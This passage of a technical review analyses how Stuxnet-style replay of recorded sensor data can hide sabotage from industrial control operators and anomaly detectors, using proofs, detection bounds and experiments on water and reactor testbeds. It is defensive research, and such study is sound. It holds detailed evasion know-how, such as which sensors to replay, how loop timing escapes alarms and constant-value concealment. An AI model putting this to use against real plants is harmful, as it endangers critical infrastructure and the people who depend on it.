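Howser (2015), in *Using Information Flow Methods to Secure Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrates nondeducibility with an encryption device. If the device draws extra power only when it encrypts a message, someone who measures the power can deduce which messages are secret. If it encrypts every message and then sends either the encrypted or the plain version, its power use doesn't reveal which messages are secret. Designers usually want nondeducibility because it protects secrets, but Stuxnet used it against the operators.

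The full proof is in a dissertation by Howser (2014), *Multiple security domain nondeducibility in cyber-physical systems*. Let φ be the statement "the centrifuge is spinning within the desired range". It is nondeducible for an observer if two conditions hold:

1. Either φ or its opposite is true, and never both.
2. The observer has no valuation function for φ, meaning no way to find out from the observer's position which of the two is true.

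Howser uses a logic of belief and trust to trace the reports upwards from the centrifuge. Its central rule is that if *i* believes that *j* reported φ, and *i* trusts *j* about φ, then *i* believes φ. The logic applies "believe" to machines as well as people, and what a PLC "believes" is roughly the value it acts on.

Suppose the centrifuge leaves its range. The sensor correctly reports this, but Stuxnet intercepts the report and sends the PLC a false one indicating normal operation. The PLC trusts what looks like a sensor reading, so it believes φ. The monitoring computer trusts the PLC, and the operator trusts the monitoring computer. All three would receive exactly the same report if the centrifuge had stayed within its range.

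The argument becomes very short if *R* stands for the report that gets past Stuxnet:

*R*(in range) = *R*(out of range), so *f*(*R*(in range)) = *f*(*R*(out of range)) for any calculation *f*.

The calculation could be a fixed alarm limit, a simulation or a neural network. The proof holds even though Howser's model gives the PLC a secure link to the monitoring computer.

Like Nourian and Madnick, Howser mixes the two attacks, because the model concerns rotor speed but has the PLC accept false readings as real. The proof would describe the overpressure attack well if pressure replaced speed.

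The proof also shows that anyone with direct access to the measurement can still deduce the true state, which would defeat the deception. Howser therefore recommends a physical speedometer hard-wired to a siren and a flashing red light. This works only if the attacker cannot alter the equipment and the operators distrust their screens enough to heed it. They are more likely to heed a siren than a dial that somebody has to go and read.

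Howser goes too far in concluding that the replay of valid readings means any search for internal inconsistencies is "doomed". That follows only in a model where each report is a yes or no. Real readings contain more information, and the repetition of the 21-second recording was itself an inconsistency. Howser also admits that recording a message before passing it on causes a small delay, which a PLC might detect by timing its messages closely.

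The treatment of outside observers is also weak. According to one theorem, the rotor speed is nondeducible for them as well, but Howser writes earlier that a physical system cannot easily hide its actions from outside observation. Staff who could hear the rotors slow down would have had information that never passed through the PLC.

The method is more useful for choosing measurements than for proving that detection is impossible. *Multiple Security Domain Nondeducibility Air Traffic Surveillance Systems* (Thudimilla and McMillin, 2017) uses it to determine which additional inputs, and which facts about the physics of flight, would reveal the system's true state. For Natanz, an engineer could check whether each possible measurement would still differ between normal and dangerous pressure if the PLC were infected.

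*Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2020) uses game theory to describe deceptive manipulations like Stuxnet's. It models them as games in which the players may have very different ideas of what game they are playing. The operators at Natanz thought they were running an unreliable plant and did not know that attackers were sabotaging it.

### Would anyone have found these threats beforehand?

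Nourian and Madnick knew how Stuxnet worked when they began, so it is not surprising that their analysis found the weaknesses the worm exploited. They want to show that designers could have found these weaknesses in advance, but a good explanation after the attack is not enough to show that.

Nourian and Madnick reply by pointing to T5, the threat of delayed results, which they identified although Stuxnet did not exploit it. Late feedback is a standard item in STPA, so an analyst would reach T5 without knowing anything about Stuxnet. But Nourian and Madnick also list actions that come too soon or too late among the hazards that traditional methods cover. T5 is therefore modest evidence that a systematic checklist can find threats beyond the known attack, but it is not evidence that CAST finds more than other methods.

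Analysts can use STPA before a loss occurs. Khan's 2019 thesis, *Using a system-theoretic approach to identify cyber-vulnerabilities and mitigations*, uses it to analyse electricity generation and distribution at MIT's working utilities plant. This example doesn't tell us how many of the threats that matter an analyst would find.

Nourian and Madnick do not offer a fair test of STPA-Sec against FMEA and STRIDE. Such a test would give two teams the drawings of a similar plant without telling either about Stuxnet. One team would use STPA-Sec and the other would use FMEA and STRIDE. The test would measure whether either team noticed that one infected PLC could deceive the plant's program and the operators at the same time.

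The objection that these analyses model the plant too simply has a stronger answer. Even a rough diagram shows that the operators' feedback passes through components that nobody checks, and a more detailed one would confirm this. But a designer would need the omitted details to make a repair. The vibration sensors and the separate pressure controllers were the obvious places to look for feedback that did not depend on the PLC's program.

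The analysis also ends at the operator, while CAST normally continues up to management and regulators. The presentation *Cyber Safety* (Van Eikema Hommes, Salim and colleagues, 2015) traces the theft of payment-card data from the US retailer TJX in this way, from a shop's wireless network up to the company's management, the payment-card industry's security standard and state legislators. It reports, for example, that no single person at TJX was responsible for cyber security. Of the eight recommendations from this CAST analysis, Canada's privacy commission had made two, and the US Federal Trade Commission had made one and come close to another. The comparison comes from researchers who promote CAST, and the regulators may have had narrower aims. The presentation lists Stuxnet as a second application but gives no findings about it.

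In *Using a systems-theoretic approach to analyze cyber attacks on cyber-physical systems* (2017), Whyte applied CAST to a well-publicized attack on such a system. Whyte's recommendation was also organizational: a security operations centre with clearly defined responsibilities.

A similar analysis of Natanz, in keeping with Young and Leveson's approach, would examine who approved changes to the PLCs' programs, who checked the computers that engineers connected to them, and why frequent centrifuge failures had come to seem normal. Nourian and Madnick could reply that outsiders know very little about how the Iranian organization worked, whereas anyone can study Stuxnet's code.

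## Why can a detector trained on normal data accept replayed data?

Howser's argument works because the operator's false report is identical to a true one. But real readings fluctuate, so a recording of a healthy plant never exactly matches its current healthy readings. A detector can use this mismatch only if the recording differs systematically from current normal data. Without such a difference, even the best detector can do no better than guessing.

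### A limit on every detector

Let P be the probability distribution of a detector's inputs in normal operation, and Q the distribution of its inputs during an attack. An input is everything the detector receives before it decides, including commands, timestamps and the order of the readings. Every detector divides the possible inputs into those that raise an alarm and those that don't. If S is the set that raises an alarm, the false-alarm probability is P(S) and the probability of an alarm under attack is Q(S).

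The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of inputs. S is one such set, so

Q(S) − P(S) ≤ TV(P, Q).

The proof also covers detectors that decide partly at random, because their alarm probabilities are averages over fixed sets. In *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) state the same limit in terms of errors, as the probability of a miss plus the probability of a false alarm being at least 1 − TV. A detector that raises an alarm whenever an input is more likely under attack than in normal operation reaches this limit, but to build it, an engineer would have to know Q, which the attacker controls.

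Suppose a pressure reading can take only three values, and the attacker happened to record during a slightly low hour.

| | 4.9 bar | 5.0 bar | 5.1 bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation (P) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Replay (Q) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, or 0.05. A detector that raises an alarm at every reading of 4.9 reaches the limit, with alarms on 30% of replayed readings and 25% of normal ones, but nobody would tolerate so many false alarms. If the plant accepts false alarms on only 0.5% of normal readings, the limit on the alarm probability under attack is 5.5%. The best detector in this example reaches only 0.6%, because a reading of 4.9 is only 1.2 times as likely in the recording as in normal operation.

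If the two rows were identical, the distance would be zero and the alarm probability under attack would equal the false-alarm probability. A larger neural network, more training data or examples of past attacks could only change the choice of S, and no S can distinguish P from Q when they are equal. The defender has to change what the detector receives, by adding an input that the attacker does not control or by judging more readings together.

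Judging more readings together helps because small differences add up. Engineers often measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much likelier an input is under attack than in normal operation, taken over inputs from the attack. In the example it is

0.30 × ln(0.30/0.25) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.25) ≈ 0.010

per reading, and for independent readings it grows in proportion to their number. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic use the inequality TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)). It puts a ceiling on the detector's advantage of about 0.10 for one reading, 0.44 for 21 readings and 0.98 for 300. These are only ceilings, and *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) warns that the divergence may be a poor measure of stealth for short records.

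This accumulation also explains why researchers disagree about what counts as a stealthy attack. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) limits the average divergence per time step, so the total can keep growing and a detector that runs long enough may eventually find the attack. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic require the detector's advantage to stay below a fixed value at all times. A long recording from a slightly different hour could meet the first, weaker definition but not the second. This reasoning doesn't apply to a short loop, which supplies no new independent readings after it has played once.

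### Why a 21-second loop would usually raise no alarm

The detector that Erba and colleagues attack has its threshold at the 99.5th percentile of the reconstruction errors in its training data. About one normal moment in 200 therefore exceeds the threshold. Suppose such a detector had received the 21-second recording from Natanz. Assume that it scores each second separately, that the errors in different seconds are independent, and that the recording replaces every input. The probability that none of the 21 recorded seconds raises an alarm is

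0.995²¹ ≈ 0.90.

The same readings produce the same errors in every round, so a recording that raises no alarm in the first round will raise none for the rest of the attack, whatever the true pressure. About 9.5% of recordings would contain exactly one second that raises an alarm. That alarm would occur once in every round, about 380 times in the longest possible replay.

A healthy plant would produce about 40 false alarms in the same two hours. Averaged over all possible recordings, the replay would also produce 40, consistent with the general limit, but nine recordings in ten would produce none. Two hours without a false alarm would be very unusual for this detector, but it can't detect that because it scores each second separately.

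The figure of 0.90 depends heavily on the assumptions. Errors in neighbouring seconds usually resemble each other, so false alarms come in bursts. If each burst lasted five seconds and the overall rate stayed at 0.5%, the chance of a clean recording would rise to about 0.975. Stuxnet's wait for a steady period would probably have raised the chance further. But a plant may have drifted since engineers trained the detector, which could raise the false-alarm rate. At a rate of 2%, the chance would fall to 0.65.

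Many detectors score several moments together. For the WADI data, Erba and colleagues average the error over the last 60 seconds before comparing it with the threshold. Those 60 seconds would hold nearly three rounds of a 21-second loop, so the average would hardly change, and the detector would be either almost always silent or almost always in alarm. Silence is more likely, because one high error among 20 low ones would usually not raise the average above the threshold.

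Other detectors take several consecutive readings at once, so they would also receive the jump from the last recorded reading back to the first, once every 21 seconds. Even so, the output of any detector that uses a fixed number of recent readings and doesn't change over time would start repeating every 21 seconds. If such a detector raises no alarm during one full cycle, it will raise none in later cycles.

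### What happens when the controller also uses the recording

In a closed loop, the controller responds to the replayed readings, and its commands might reveal the replay. The control engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli analysed this possibility in 2009. Their paper *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* compares the attack to playing back recorded security camera video during a break-in. The attacker has to wait until the plant runs steadily but doesn't need a mathematical model of it.

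Mo and Sinopoli study a linear system, in which effects are proportional to their causes. *An Optimal Linear Dynamic Detection Method for Replay Attack in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khazraei, Kebriaei and Salmasi, 2019) sets out the derivation step by step. The version below simplifies that paper's notation and applies it to the pressure vessel, now with a valve that adjusts the flow continuously. All pressures are differences from the target of 5 bar.

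| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| x(t) | true state of the process at time step t | true pressure |
| y(t) | sensor reading | pressure reading |
| u(t) | command | valve adjustment |
| w(t), v(t) | random disturbance of the process and random sensor noise, both with mean zero | small pressure changes |
| A | how the state carries over to the next step | 1 |
| B | effect of the command on the state | 1 |
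| C | how the state appears in the reading | 1 |
| x̂(t) | predicted state before the reading arrives | predicted pressure |
| z(t) | estimated state after the reading arrives | estimated pressure |
| r(t) | residual, the reading minus its predicted value | surprise in the reading |
| L | Kalman gain, the weight given to the residual | 0.5 |
| K | control gain, which turns the estimate into a command | −0.2 |
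| H | normal covariance of the residual | (0.1 bar)² |
| I | identity matrix | 1 |

For a larger plant, the states, commands and readings are lists of numbers, and the capital letters are matrices. The process follows

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t), with readings y(t) = C x(t) + v(t).

The controller relies on a Kalman filter, a procedure that predicts the next reading from a model and then corrects the prediction when the reading arrives. Each time step has four calculations:

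1. r(t) = y(t) − C x̂(t)
2. z(t) = x̂(t) + L r(t)
3. u(t) = K z(t)
4. x̂(t+1) = A z(t) + B u(t)

The detector calculates g(t) = r(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ r(t), where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and raises an alarm when g(t) exceeds a threshold η. With one sensor, g(t) is the squared residual divided by its normal variance. In normal operation, g(t) follows a chi-squared distribution, so engineers can choose η to obtain a false-alarm probability α. For one sensor and α = 0.5%, η is 7.88, so the detector raises an alarm when the residual exceeds 0.28 bar in either direction.

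Now the attacker starts a replay at time 0. Let x̂′(t) and r′(t) be the prediction and the residual that the filter calculated when the recorded reading was new. Combining the four calculations gives

x̂(t+1) = (A + BK) [(I − LC) x̂(t) + L y(t)].

The predictions x̂′ followed the same formula with the same readings. Subtracting one version from the other cancels the readings and leaves

x̂(t+1) − x̂′(t+1) = Γ [x̂(t) − x̂′(t)], where Γ = (A + BK)(I − LC).

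The gap between the two predictions is therefore multiplied by Γ at every step. If the gap was d when the replay began, the residual during the replay is

r(t) = r′(t) − C Γᵗ d.

The term r′(t) is an ordinary residual from a day of normal operation, and the other term comes only from the switch to the recording. Neither the true state x(t) nor the attacker's effect on the process appears in the equation, so a pressure of 9 bar leaves the same residual as a pressure of 5 bar.

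Whether the gap shrinks or grows depends on the eigenvalues of Γ, the factors by which Γ stretches or shrinks a gap in particular directions. If all of them have an absolute value below 1, the gap shrinks toward zero and the alarm probability falls to α. If any has an absolute value above 1, the gap grows until the detector is almost certain to raise an alarm. Liu, Mo and Johansson give the same condition in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*.

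For the vessel, Γ = (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Suppose the gap was 0.1 bar when the replay began, about as large as the residual's normal fluctuation.

| Reading after the switch | Remaining gap | Probability of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.100 bar | 3.5% |
| Second | 0.040 bar | 0.9% |
| Third | 0.016 bar | 0.56% |
| Fourth | 0.006 bar | 0.51% |
| Much later | almost 0 | 0.5% |

The detector has a small extra chance for about three seconds, if readings arrive once a second, and none worth mentioning after that.

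Γ can be unstable even when engineers design both the controller and the filter to be stable. In normal operation, prediction errors evolve according to A(I − LC), and the commands cancel out because the real process responds to them as the filter predicts. A recording doesn't respond to commands, so the filter's own commands add the term BK. Khazraei, Kebriaei and Salmasi point out that nothing guarantees that the resulting product is stable.

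For a loop with one state and one sensor, however, Γ is always stable, because its factor A + BK lies between −1 and 1 and its factor 1 − LC lies between 0 and 1. The alarm rate of a chi-squared detector on a single pressure loop of this type will therefore always return to the false-alarm rate. In larger plants Γ may be stable or unstable, and engineers can calculate its eigenvalues before they rely on such a detector.

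*Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) extends the result to continuous time, finding the same division between stable and unstable cases. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) extends it to a controller with its own internal memory, proving that the detection rate converges to the false-alarm rate. Even an unstable Γ doesn't protect against every form of false feedback. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues show in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that detectors which only observe can fail against an attacker who knows the model and has access to enough inputs and outputs.

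The derivation assumes a linear process in steady operation and a recording as long as the attack. With a 21-second loop, a new gap would appear each time the recording restarted, although in the vessel it would fade long before the next restart. The derivation doesn't directly cover neural networks. But once the gap has faded, the readings and the controller's commands together have the same distribution as in normal operation. The general limit then applies to any detector that receives only those readings and commands, provided that its memory doesn't reach back to the switch or to the original recording.

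### The traces that a replay can leave

A replay can still differ from current normal data in several ways, some of which last only a few seconds.

Switching from true to recorded readings leaves a trace, because the last true reading and the first recorded one come from different moments. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Attack Detection Based on Parity Space Method for Cyber-Physical Systems*, call this disturbance a ripple. Their method combines a short window of readings and commands so that the unknown state cancels out, leaving only noise in normal operation. When the window contains both true and recorded data, the variance of the result changes, though its average stays at zero if the plant is steady. With a window of ten readings, the change lasts nine time steps.

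A similar ripple appears when the replay stops. Zhao and colleagues use this pattern to distinguish a replay from a permanent fault, which doesn't leave a ripple of limited length. The ripple can be hard to detect, though. Suppose it doubles the variance of a single residual and the false-alarm rate is 0.5%. A bound that Zhao and colleagues derive limits the detection rate for that reading to 2/7.88, or about 25%. If the residual is normally distributed, the rate is only 4.7%. Better control makes the ripple smaller, because when the state fluctuates less, its values at any two moments are closer.

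A replay is much easier to detect if the plant has changed its operating point since the recording. If the vessel now runs at 5.4 bar and the attacker recorded it at 5.0, the reading drops abruptly by 0.4 bar when the replay starts. After that, the detector receives ordinary readings for 5.0 bar, which it may accept if its training data included that pressure. To detect the mismatch later, it would need the current target or some other current input. Stuxnet also reduced the risk of such a mismatch by waiting for the plant to be steady.

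A recording also can't respond to new commands, so the pressure reading wouldn't fall if an operator opened the vent. The automatic controller usually doesn't produce this kind of contradiction between command and reading. A controller that calculates its command only from the current reading repeats the recorded command when it receives the recorded reading. Zhao and colleagues show that the commands of a stable linear controller with memory converge to the recorded ones. The contradiction therefore has to come from outside the control loop, for example from an operator, a change in the production schedule or a watermark.

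The detector also has to receive the true commands. Zhao and colleagues find that if the attacker replaces both commands and readings with matching recordings, the residual returns to its normal statistics as soon as recorded data fill the window. Stuxnet recorded the PLC's outputs as well as its inputs, so a detector that took its commands from the infected PLC might have received old commands along with the old readings.

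Sensors the attacker leaves alone can expose a replay even when every replayed reading looks normal. Suppose pressure and inflow are either both high or both low, each half the time. If the attacker replays only the pressure, from an unrelated period, the two will disagree half the time. Neither sensor shows anything unusual by itself, but the total variation distance between normal and replayed pairs is 0.5, and a detector that checks whether the two readings agree could flag half the replayed pairs without any false alarms. Erba and colleagues found that replay hid attacks poorly unless the attacker controlled nearly all the inputs.

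The untouched sensor has to measure something related to what the replayed sensor measures. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (2026) describes blind spots in detectors that combine several sources, where an attacker can cause harm by changing some sources without changing the detector's evidence. It also proves that, for small manipulations, adding an independent check never reduces the evidence that an attack with a given effect must leave. An attacker with a fixed recording can't tailor the readings to a blind spot and would reach one only by luck.

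Finally, a detector that scores one moment at a time ignores the repetition in a loop. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* shows that an attack can be detectable either because it changes the distribution of individual residuals or because it makes residuals at different times depend on each other. A 21-second loop creates very strong dependence, since each residual soon matches the one 21 seconds earlier. Detecting this dependence requires a separate test for repetition.

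### Which models can represent these traces?

Learned detectors differ in what they compare. The autoencoder in this table reconstructs all the readings from one moment, the forecasting model predicts the next readings from recent ones, and the last model does so from recent readings and commands.

| Trace | Autoencoder | Forecasting model | Forecasting model with commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to the recording | no, if the attacker replays every input | yes, for a few readings | yes, for a few readings |
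| Changed operating point | only if a current input reveals it | at the switch, and later only if a current input reveals it | yes, if it receives the current target |
| Command without a response | no | no | yes, if it receives the true command |
| Disagreement with untouched sensors | yes, within the same moment | yes, including delayed effects | yes, including delayed effects |
| Repetition of the recording | no | only if its memory is longer than the loop | only if its memory is longer than the loop |

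Engineers can give an autoencoder readings from several moments at once, or include valve positions among its inputs, which makes it more like the detectors in the other two columns. But a valve position is a reading from the plant, not a command, so an attacker can replay it along with the pressure if both come from the same PLC.

The training data must also contain enough examples of the relationship for the model to learn it. If operators hardly ever opened the vent while engineers collected the data, the model can't learn how quickly the pressure should fall. A long memory doesn't guarantee that the detector will flag repetition either. A forecasting model is trained to predict accurately, and it could use the loop to predict the next reading almost perfectly. Its error would then fall, and the detector would treat the replay as especially normal.

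Even a trace that the model represents may not raise an alarm, because the detector averages the errors across sensors. With the threshold of 0.005 from the earlier example and readings on a scale from 0 to 1, one sensor out of three can reach the threshold alone if its reconstruction is off by about 0.12. With the 82 sensors in WADI, it would have to be off by 0.64. Engineers could set a lower threshold for the larger model, since an average over many sensors fluctuates less in normal operation, but an error in one sensor would still count for less.

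Averaging over time has the same effect on the switch. If the normal error is 0.001 and the detector averages over 60 seconds, a five-second disturbance needs an average error of about 0.049, nearly ten times the threshold, to trigger an alarm. *OT-DETECT* (2026) derives the trade-off between misses and false alarms for a detector that adds up evidence over time, and shows that limiting both requires a longer detection window when the attack is weak. A longer window doesn't help detect the switch to a recording, because the disturbance is over after a few readings.

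## How have learned detectors performed against replay in experiments?

When researchers replaced every reading with a recorded one, learned detectors flagged almost no attacks, as expected, because a detector cannot distinguish between inputs that look the same. Replaying only some of the readings often made the attack easier to detect, because the untouched sensors contradicted the recording, but in a few tests it hid the attack almost completely.

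Most of these experiments used edited stored data rather than attacks on a running plant. This makes the results easy to compare, but the simulated attacker has perfect timing and access.

### Two water systems and one autoencoder

In 2020, Erba and colleagues used data from a simulated water network and a real one to test an autoencoder that two of them, Taormina and Galelli, had published in 2018.

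The simulated data set is BATADAL (Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms), named after a competition held in 2016 and 2017. It has 43 variables: 7 tank levels, 12 pressures, and 24 flow and on/off readings for pumps and a valve. The training data cover a year of normal operation, and the test data contain 14 attacks. The organizers had already falsified some readings in the original test data to conceal attacks, so Erba and colleagues simulated the attacks again without concealment, recording each variable every 15 minutes.

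WADI is a working water distribution testbed at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, with two elevated reservoirs, six consumer tanks and three PLCs. The detector received readings from 82 sensors every second. Erba and colleagues trained it on 14 days of normal operation and tested it on 15 attacks over two days.

The autoencoder's training data contained no attacks. When the attacks were not concealed, its recall was 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI, with a false-alarm rate of about 1% on both.

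Erba and colleagues replayed normal readings from the same hour of an earlier day, using a recording as long as the attack. To hide a 50-hour attack, for example, they replayed 50 hours of readings from three days before. Water use tends to follow a daily rhythm, so the replayed readings stayed close to the values the detector predicted for that hour. A short loop like Stuxnet's could not have followed that rhythm.

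### What happened when attackers replayed everything

Replaying all 43 BATADAL readings reduced the detector's recall from 0.60 to 0, and replaying all 82 WADI readings reduced it from 0.68 to 0.07. The attacker needed no knowledge of the detector and no computing power.

Erba and colleagues then tried two other kinds of neural network on BATADAL. An LSTM (long short-term memory) network processed eight consecutive sets of readings, covering two hours, and a convolutional network processed two sets. Recall fell to 0 for both, so two hours of data did not help the LSTM detect the replay.

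Neural networks are not the only detectors with this weakness. Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, tested four detectors of other types:

- PASAD, which learns the typical patterns of one sensor over time and measures how far recent readings have departed from them
- a rule-based detector, which searches the training data for combinations of readings and equipment states that normally occur together
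- an autoregressive detector, which predicts one pressure sensor from its last 20 readings and adds up the errors
- a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that learns a boundary between normal and abnormal data

The table combines the results of both studies. SWaT is a water treatment testbed at the same university as WADI. The false-alarm rates are from before the replay.

| Detector | Data | Readings used | Recall without replay | Recall with everything replayed | False-alarm rate |
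|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | BATADAL | 43 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder | WADI | 82 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| LSTM network | BATADAL | 43 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Convolutional network | BATADAL | 43 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.01 |
| PASAD | SWaT | 1 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Rule-based | BATADAL | 43 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Autoregressive | BATADAL | 1 | 0.28 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| SVM | SWaT simulator | 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

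In every row except WADI, recall fell to about the false-alarm rate or below it, as expected when the detector can't distinguish a recording from current normal data. On WADI, the detector still flagged 7% of the time steps under attack. A single long replay with an unusual stretch could explain this.

None of the eight detectors was trained on replays. The SVM's training data did also include other abnormal data, which its developers produced by randomly changing the PLC programs in a simulator. It detected everything before the replay but almost nothing during it. Erba and Tippenhauer also trained a version on normal data alone and found that it resisted their attacks about as well as the original, so the abnormal examples made little difference.

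PASAD and the autoregressive detector each monitor a single sensor, so replaying all of a detector's input means replaying one signal. A plant could run one such detector per sensor, but none of them would check whether the sensors' readings agree with each other.

The rule-based and autoregressive detectors missed more than half of the time steps under attack even without any concealment. Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild both from their published descriptions and could not reproduce the rule-based detector's published results on SWaT or WADI. A better implementation might detect more of the unconcealed attacks, but a full replay of good normal data would still leave it very little to detect.

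Another test suggests that several of these detectors had learned less about the process than their recall implied. Erba and Tippenhauer replaced each reading with a constant, its long-term average, throughout the attack. Recall fell to 0.06 for PASAD and to practically zero for the rule-based and autoregressive detectors, so an attacker wouldn't need a realistic recording to evade these three. An operator would probably notice such a flat line at once, but the rule-based detector missed it partly because many of its rules apply only when something changes.

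The SVM still detected all the constant readings. It compared three sensors at two moments, 100 time steps apart, and needed both the comparison between sensors and the comparison over time. When Erba and Tippenhauer retrained it on only one moment, or on two moments but only one sensor, holding each sensor at a constant value reduced its recall to zero.

The published version of this work, *Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2022), covers six detectors and reaches the same general conclusion. Against every detector, at least one simple attack that required no knowledge of the plant or the detector worked better than earlier attacks designed to deceive neural networks.

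### Sensors that contradict the recording

Because an attacker may control only some of the sensors, Erba and colleagues repeated their replay with smaller sets. They chose most of the sets to suit the attacker, but one set for each system consisted of the sensors connected to a single PLC. They also tried false readings computed to look normal to the detector. With few sensors, these worked much better than replay, and on WADI they cut recall to 0.12 with only 4 of the 82 sensors.

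| BATADAL: sensors replayed | Recall | WADI: sensors replayed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.60 | none | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 2 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 4 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 10 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 20 | 0.87 |
| 25 | 0.94 | 30 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.83 | 60 | 0.70 |
| 35 | 0.69 | 70 | 0.55 |
| all 43 | 0 | all 82 | 0.07 |
| those on one PLC | 0.36 | those on one PLC | 0.64 |

On the BATADAL dataset, replaying between 2 and 35 sensors made the attack easier to detect than replaying none, because the replayed readings could contradict the live ones. For example, a replayed tank level might rise while a live sensor showed that the pump filling the tank was off. With 25 sensors replayed, the detector flagged 94% of the time steps under attack, compared with 60% when none were replayed.

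Recall fell again as more sensors were replayed, leaving fewer live readings that could conflict with the recording. When the number of replayed sensors rose from 25 to 40 of 43, recall fell from 0.89 to 0.26 for the LSTM network and from 0.96 to 0.32 for the convolutional network.

Erba and colleagues' results don't support their general conclusion that replay fails to hide an attack unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the readings. On WADI, replaying 70 of the 82 sensors (85%) lowered recall from 0.68 to 0.55. Replaying very small sets also lowered it, to 0.44 with four sensors. On BATADAL, replaying 40 of the 43 sensors (93%) cut the recall of both the LSTM and the convolutional network by more than half.

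The results were another exception when an attacker replayed readings from only the sensors connected to one PLC. Recall fell to 0.36 on BATADAL and was 0.64 on WADI. Erba and colleagues describe the WADI result as an increase, although it is slightly below the original 0.68.

The choice of sensors probably explains much of this. Erba and colleagues replayed the sensors that their computed attacks had altered most often, except in the single-PLC tests, and those sensors were likely the ones that revealed the attack. Replaying a few of them removes the strongest evidence and adds only a few contradictions between replayed and true readings. Replaying more sensors adds more contradictions, until hardly any true readings are left. Sensors on the same PLC often measure the same pumping station, so their recordings agree with each other and contradict true readings only where that station connects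 to the rest of the network. Without testing the detector first, an attacker would find it hard to predict whether replaying a given set of sensors would make the attack easier or harder to detect.

The choice of detector matters as much as which sensors are replayed. On the same BATADAL data, Erba and Tippenhauer found that replaying four readings, from at most three of the network's nine PLCs, reduced the rule-based detector's recall from 0.47 to 0.01. With four readings replayed, the autoencoder's recall was 0.68, higher than without any replay. The rule-based detector also received the untouched readings, and its rules were meant to link sensors to each other, but they evidently did not cover the contradictions the replay created.

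The SVM made better use of its untouched sensors. Its recall was still 0.96 when the attacker replayed one of its three readings and 0.77 when the attacker replayed two.

#### False readings on a working network

Erba, Murillo and colleagues (2024), in *On Practical Realization of Evasion Attacks for Industrial Control Systems*, point out that editing a stored data set assumes an extremely capable attacker, one who can observe and change readings anywhere in the system immediately and without causing errors. To test a more realistic case, they emulated the PLCs and communication network of the town in BATADAL and sent the false readings across that network. An autoencoder received 39 sensor readings and equipment states.

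Replaying one to four readings moderately raised or lowered recall. In an attack that made a tank overflow, replaying four readings raised recall from 0.35 to 0.47. In an attack that drained a tank, replaying the tank's level lowered recall from 1.00 to 0.85. The tanks started at random levels in each simulation, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

One attack needed no concealment at all. It ended before the tank overflowed, and the detector missed it completely.

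Replaying whole network messages instead of just the values inside them was unreliable. When the attacker did this for several readings at once, the network software reported errors, and some readings stayed frozen while others came from the recording. This accidental mixture sometimes hid the attack best. In one overflow attack, it reduced recall from 0.25 to 0.05, equal to the detector's false-alarm rate. The detector was no more likely to raise an alarm during the attack than during normal operation, even though at least 35 of its 39 inputs were true.

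This result suggests that untouched sensors can't generally be relied on to expose a hidden attack. Their readings contain evidence of it, but a detector that averages errors over dozens of readings may miss that evidence. The detector in this case missed three-quarters of the attack even when nothing was done to hide it.

### A 20-second loop at a research reactor

The experiment most like Stuxnet's short loop used data from PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University with fully digital controls. In *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*, Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025) took 20 seconds of readings from steady operation and repeated them five times during an emergency shutdown. The false readings made the reactor appear to be running at high power while its control rods were dropping into the core.

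The detector was an autoencoder that processed ten seconds of readings at a time. It received nine signals:

- three measurements of neutrons and reactor power
- the positions of three control rods
- three signals that show whether each rod is moving in, moving out or standing still

Vasili and colleagues created six versions of the attack, replaying one signal in the first and six in the last. They never replayed the three signals for rod movement, and they explain that they left these alone so that the detector could find the deviation.

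The autoencoder was trained on recordings of complete reactor runs, from start-up to shutdown, and then tuned on recordings of emergency shutdowns. The training data contained no replays, but the model did learn in detail how the signals normally behave during an emergency shutdown, which is the event the attacker tried to hide. All 24 recorded emergency shutdowns were used for tuning or validation, so it is unclear whether the one used for the attacks was new to the model.

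With the recommended alarm threshold, the detector classified between 96% and 98% of the time steps correctly in the six attack data sets. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the replay lasted only 100 of the roughly 800 seconds in each data set, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right 87.5% of the time. With a higher threshold and one replayed signal, the detector scored 86%, slightly below that baseline.

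Even so, the detector worked at the recommended threshold. Its 96% accuracy means it was wrong for about 32 seconds. If all of those errors were missed seconds of replay, it would still have flagged about two-thirds of the attack.

The detector raised false alarms on normal data about 3% of the time, roughly three times the autoencoder's rate on WADI. The threshold also benefits from hindsight, because Vasili and colleagues show how each threshold performed on the replayed data, though they note that engineers would normally set it from normal data alone. A plant that had never experienced a replay could not compare thresholds this way.

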